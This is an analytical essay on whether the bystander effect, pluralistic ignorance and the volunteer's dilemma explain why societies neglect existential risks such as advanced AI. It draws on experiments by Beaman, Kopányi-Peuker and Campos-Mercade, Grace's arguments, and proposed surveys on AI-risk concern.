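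The usual evidence is an experiment that Arthur Beaman and colleagues published in 1978. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a revision page for school students, presents it as a test of whether people can learn to overcome bystander apathy. Some students heard a lecture on Latané and Darley's research and others heard one on an unrelated subject. Two weeks later, in what seemed to be a separate study, each student and a confederate passed a man who might have needed help. The confederate ignored him. Of the students who had heard the bystander lecture, 43% stopped to help, compared with 25% of the others.

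That is a useful improvement from a single lecture, but "strongly" overstates it, since more than half of the informed students still walked past. The two percentages also do not show whether the lecture weakened the bystander effect, because hearing about people who fail to help may have made students more helpful in every situation. Testing this would require comparing how often informed and uninformed students stop when they are alone. Programmes that train students to step in when they see a risk of sexual assault do not isolate the benefit of knowing about the effect either, because they also teach practical skills.

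Yudkowsky himself wondered what would happen in a crowd where everyone knew about the bystander effect, since he thought informed people might act because they believe they are the only ones present who know about it. If he is right about their motive, the lecture should help less in such a crowd, because each person could again wait for somebody else. But if the lecture works by teaching people to distrust the calm of others, it should help at least as much when everyone has heard it. Beaman's confederate ignored the man on purpose, so we cannot tell from the experiment which would happen.

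## Whether results from small groups apply to risks that face everyone

The bystander experiments lasted a few minutes, and any one participant could have solved the problem by walking down a corridor. An existential risk can last for decades and threatens billions of people. In *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, Schubert (2022) notes that people have cited the bystander effect to explain why the world does not invest more in reducing the dangers of advanced AI, and asks how much this effect should worry us. The answer depends partly on how much diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance rely on conditions that exist only in the laboratory.

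### Differences between the laboratory and an existential risk

Nobody is the only witness to a danger that threatens everyone, so researchers cannot compare how people respond to it alone and in groups. Grace guesses that society does much more about AI risk and climate change than its members would if each were cut off from everyone else on the subject. Having billions of other witnesses does not weaken diffusion of responsibility, but it may not strengthen it much either. In an experiment reported in *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker 2018), people in groups of about 100 were at least as willing to volunteer as people in groups of 15. The total number of witnesses matters even less for pluralistic ignorance, because a person can only watch the few dozen people they know and whoever is in the news.

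People also have years to publish their worries, argue about them and run polls. This should weaken pluralistic ignorance a good deal, because it depends on people hiding their concern from one another. Talking does less to weaken diffusion of responsibility. It can correct a mistaken belief that somebody has already gone for help, but two people who agree that somebody should act can each still hope that the other will. Having years also makes it easier to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and roughly two-thirds of those waited until the last moments. Unlike those players, people trying to prevent an engineered pandemic don't know how long they have.

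Acting on an existential risk may end a person's career, whereas reporting a seizure took a minute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional retaliation. The employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. The danger to a career doesn't weaken either mechanism, because it gives people more reason to let somebody else go first, and outsiders may mistake the silence of frightened employees for confidence. However, we don't need the bystander effect to explain why someone keeps quiet to protect a job. Danger to a career also doesn't explain why people fail to do easy things, such as writing to a politician.

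Finally, one person's act does not end the danger. Someone who starts working on pandemic prevention leaves almost all of the work undone, so a second person's help is still useful. This weakens the simplest form of diffusion of responsibility, although people may instead be discouraged because their own contribution looks too small to matter. It should also weaken pluralistic ignorance, because a campaigner who spends twenty years on an unsolved problem remains visibly worried, and other people have many chances to notice.

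### Grace's case for gradual concern

Grace argues that groups usually respond to danger through conversation. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each person adjusts to what the others say, and the group gradually becomes more or less worried. She recalls her boyfriend coming to her door at three in the morning to ask about a smell of smoke. If the main effect of company were crippling embarrassment, he would probably have kept the question to himself.

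Grace's other example is less favourable to groups. She was with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and discreetly searched her phone for information. Grace thinks this conversation could have built up concern too, but people answered each joke with another, so the more worried people relaxed.

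Early movers can speed up the process. Someone who walks out of a smoky building stakes their reputation on there being a fire. Those who remain have more reason to suspect one, and will feel less foolish if they follow. Once a few people have left, they can also support one another and stop caring what the people inside think. Grace suggests that by the time someone is publicly calling for action on a risk, they may already lead a movement that others can join without much embarrassment.

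Whether a few early movers lead a whole crowd to act can depend on very small differences between groups. Suppose that 100 people in a building vary in how many others must leave before they will. One person needs nobody to go first, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person leaves, the second follows, and soon the building is empty. But if the second person needs two others to go first instead of one, only the first person leaves.

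Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke study were wrong. Three people who each have doubtful evidence of danger may together have better grounds for staying put than one person with such evidence. Perhaps people check too many things when they are alone, and company restrains them. The smoke was harmless, and some students guessed that it was part of an experiment. Since no experiment of this kind is dangerous, groups might behave differently in a real fire. This is a serious objection, but reporting the smoke took about a minute, so the groups' inaction was reasonable only if they were almost certain that the smoke was harmless.

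People also voice many fears on thin evidence, so fear of embarrassment does not silence everyone. Grace observes that concerns often become associated with political sides, and a person who voices one then wins approval from their own side and is mocked only by the other. When she asked her Twitter followers, most of those who answered said they felt pressure against taking precautions more often than pressure to take them, but a decent fraction said the reverse. Still, a society can neglect large dangers even when its members often voice fears about small ones.

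The embarrassment may not be specific to fear either. Grace expects she would find it similarly hard to leave a room full of people filling in questionnaires if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. If people simply dislike standing out, they should become less reluctant to act on a risk as concern becomes common, and may eventually feel pressure to join in.

Grace lists six real dangers that seem to have made people cautious without a clear fire alarm of the kind Yudkowsky described: climate change, Covid, AI, nuclear weapons, damage to the ozone layer and recombinant DNA (combining genetic material from different organisms). She allows that the bombing of Hiroshima may have served as an alarm for nuclear weapons. The ozone and recombinant DNA cases show most clearly how concern can spread from a few people. Smaller groups had already been investigating when the US National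 Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence in 1976 that certain chemicals were destroying ozone. Several countries then banned some uses of those chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few people worried about particular experiments and grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers, though some of their colleagues kept objecting until the end.

These two cases show that people can act on ambiguous evidence without waiting for an alarm. Her list is less useful for estimating how often they do so, because she was looking for dangers that people had taken seriously. The ozone case also involved something like an alarm, since governments agreed the main treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a dramatic loss of ozone over Antarctica.

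Grace tentatively concedes that people take fewer precautions when they fear being judged, and that this slows the whole response. She also admits that the usual process of discussion does not seem obviously adequate for AI. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about whether embarrassment delays action or prevents it. A delay can be just as deadly if the danger arrives before people act, but it calls for different remedies. She suggests, for example, that people write cautious policies well in advance, when doing so will not make anyone look frightened. Governments facing a risk that may last for decades have time to do this, unlike the students in the smoky room.

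### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also do less in a group because it is in their interest. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) introduced a game that he linked to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility. Each of *N* players decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, every player receives a benefit *b*, but each player who acts loses a smaller amount, *c*.

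A player who acts is certain to get *b* − *c*. A player who abstains gets *b* unless all the others abstain too. If each abstains with probability *q*, the chance that all *N* − 1 others abstain is *q*^(*N* − 1), so abstaining is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. If every player uses the same strategy, the game is in equilibrium when acting and abstaining are worth the same, which gives

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

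The chance that nobody acts is *q* to the power of *N*. The results below assume that the cost is a tenth of the benefit.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A lone player would always act. As the group grows, each person becomes much less likely to act, even though nobody is embarrassed or mistaken about the danger. The chance that nobody acts also rises, but it never exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 10% here. The benefit of preventing extinction would be enormous compared with the cost to one helper. If *c*/*b* were one in a million, the chance that nobody acts could be no higher than that. The game can therefore explain why each person does little, but not why nobody would act against such a danger.

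Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, tested the idea with a victim who steadily lost money until somebody paid to stop the loss. The bystanders knew exactly how much help the victim needed. Most people who were the only bystander helped at once. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer and were less likely to help at all. Campos-Mercade argues that a weaker sense of duty could explain why fewer people helped, but not why those who did help waited.

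Victims nevertheless received help sooner and more often in the larger groups. About 30% of participants did not help under any conditions, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. At that rate, a lone bystander has a 30% chance of being one of them, but there is only a 0.8% chance that all four members of a group are.

Kopányi-Peuker's experiment had 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each made one decision. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

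| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Groups with at least one volunteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 67% at €5, 41% at €8 |
| 15 | 20% | 11% | All |
| 39 | 23% | 23% | All |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% | All |

According to the formula, fewer than 1% of people in the largest groups should have volunteered, but about a fifth did, and all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Only one group of each of the two largest sizes was tested at each price, so the results for those sizes are imprecise. Still, the results give no reason to expect that adding more people would eventually leave nobody willing to act. *Let George Do It*, an economics paper on the volunteer's dilemma, likewise notes that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome the temptation to let others do the work.

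### Protection that needs many contributors

Some existential risks might need only one volunteer. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article from Resources, gives the example of a massive asteroid that is known to be 25 years from hitting the Earth. Engineers know several ways to change its orbit. A "single best effort" would save everyone, and the article predicts that somebody would pay for it because the incentives are so strong. Climate change and nuclear proliferation are harder because many countries must contribute and no world government can make them.

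Protection from existential risk is a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. When that protection needs many contributors, the temptation to let others pay is worse than in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a woman values her life at $10 million, and a $1,000 donation to pandemic prevention would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Her own share of the benefit is worth one cent. If eight billion people value their lives as she does, the total benefit is $80 million. A player in the volunteer's dilemma gains by acting when nobody else will, but this woman is worse off if she donates, whatever the others do, unless she cares about other people.

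The forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so the market may not supply enough of them. A commenter replied that even a lone contributor gains enormously if the effort succeeds. This is true, but one person's donation is very unlikely to determine whether it does.

The reply is much stronger for a large country. On the same assumptions, her $1,000 would be worth about $3.4 million to the population of the United States, so the American government would have good reason to spend the money even if no other country contributed. Free-riding therefore explains neglect by individuals better than neglect by large governments. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister, gives a reason that does apply to governments,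 which is that much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to future generations, who cannot vote or pay for it now.

### Trust in government and low estimates of the risk

People may also leave a danger to the government because they find it too complicated. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, propose that people who do not understand an issue feel helpless and dependent on the government, and so trust it more and avoid information that might shake their trust. In one of their five studies, 48 students read either simple or technical descriptions of two obscure energy sources. Those who read the technical versions trusted the authorities more to manage these sources (6.3 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale).

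In another study, 163 Americans read that the country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. Those who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to avoid learning about a shortage, but only when they read that it was 40 years away. This is almost the opposite of the finding in bystander research that clearer danger weakens the bystander effect. If both findings apply to existential risk, stronger warnings could help people who are unsure whether there is a danger but lead those who feel unable to understand it to avoid the subject. However, several of Shepherd and Kay's results only just reached statistical significance, and none of the five studies concerned extinction.

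The forum post *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk* suggests explaining simpler dangers first, such as asteroids. One commenter answered that it is sensible to leave a complicated problem to specialists, since an individual who studies every existential risk will have almost no effect on any of them. This is a good answer if the specialists exist and have enough money. But anyone who assumes this without checking is making much the same assumption as someone who sees a person having a seizure and thinks that somebody has already gone for help.

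The simplest explanation is that many people think the risk is low. They may have considered the arguments and rejected them, in which case their inaction needs no further explanation. An anonymous survey could test Yudkowsky's 2017 version of the bystander argument, in which people hide their worries. If that version is right, people should report more concern in the survey than they show in public. The survey could not refute his 2008 version, in which seeing others stay calm makes people sincerely believe there is little danger.

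### Tests on AI risk

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, suggest that the bystander effect could explain why many people think AI could cause a catastrophe but do nothing about it. They propose a survey asking people how large they think the risk is, whether others are acting on it and whether they are acting themselves. They expect that, among people who see more than a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, those who think others are doing nothing will be the least likely to act.

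Pluralistic ignorance fits that prediction, because other people's inaction makes a danger look less serious or a response more embarrassing. Diffusion of responsibility predicts the reverse, since people who think nobody else is acting have nobody to leave the problem to. The survey could therefore help distinguish the two explanations. But a positive result would be hard to interpret, because people who already campaign on AI risk meet other campaigners and will naturally believe that others are acting.

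Davies and Roy-Stang propose a follow-up experiment. One group would see figures on how concerned the average person is about AI and how likely they are to act, while a control group would see statistics about the risks themselves. Everyone would then tick the actions they intended to take, such as e-mailing a politician. If the first group ticked more, Davies and Roy-Stang would count this as evidence that learning about other people's concern reduces the bystander effect. But the first group might also tick more because people treat widespread concern as evidence of danger. Asking participants to estimate the danger before and after they see the figures would help to separate these explanations. The experiment would still measure only what people say they will do, and ticking a box is much easier than acting.

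The same difficulty affects evidence from outside the laboratory. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement in which AI experts and public figures urged that the risk of extinction from AI be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of the organizers' aims was to create common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously. Four months later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In the May 2026 lecture, Leigh aimed to bring extinction risk to economists' attention and used advanced AI as the first case study.

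This is roughly what the bystander account predicts. Once respected people had voiced concern, it became less embarrassing for politicians to do the same. But ChatGPT had appeared only six months before the statement, and AI systems improved rapidly over the next three years. People who had never worried about looking foolish would also have grown more concerned as the evidence of danger became stronger, and the experts' signatures were part of that evidence. A politician also gives up little by making a speech. The incentive explanation predicts that people who agree about a danger will discuss it openly and still leave most of the demanding work to others. Better evidence for the bystander account would therefore be people making substantial sacrifices after learning that others shared their concern, without learning anything new about the danger.
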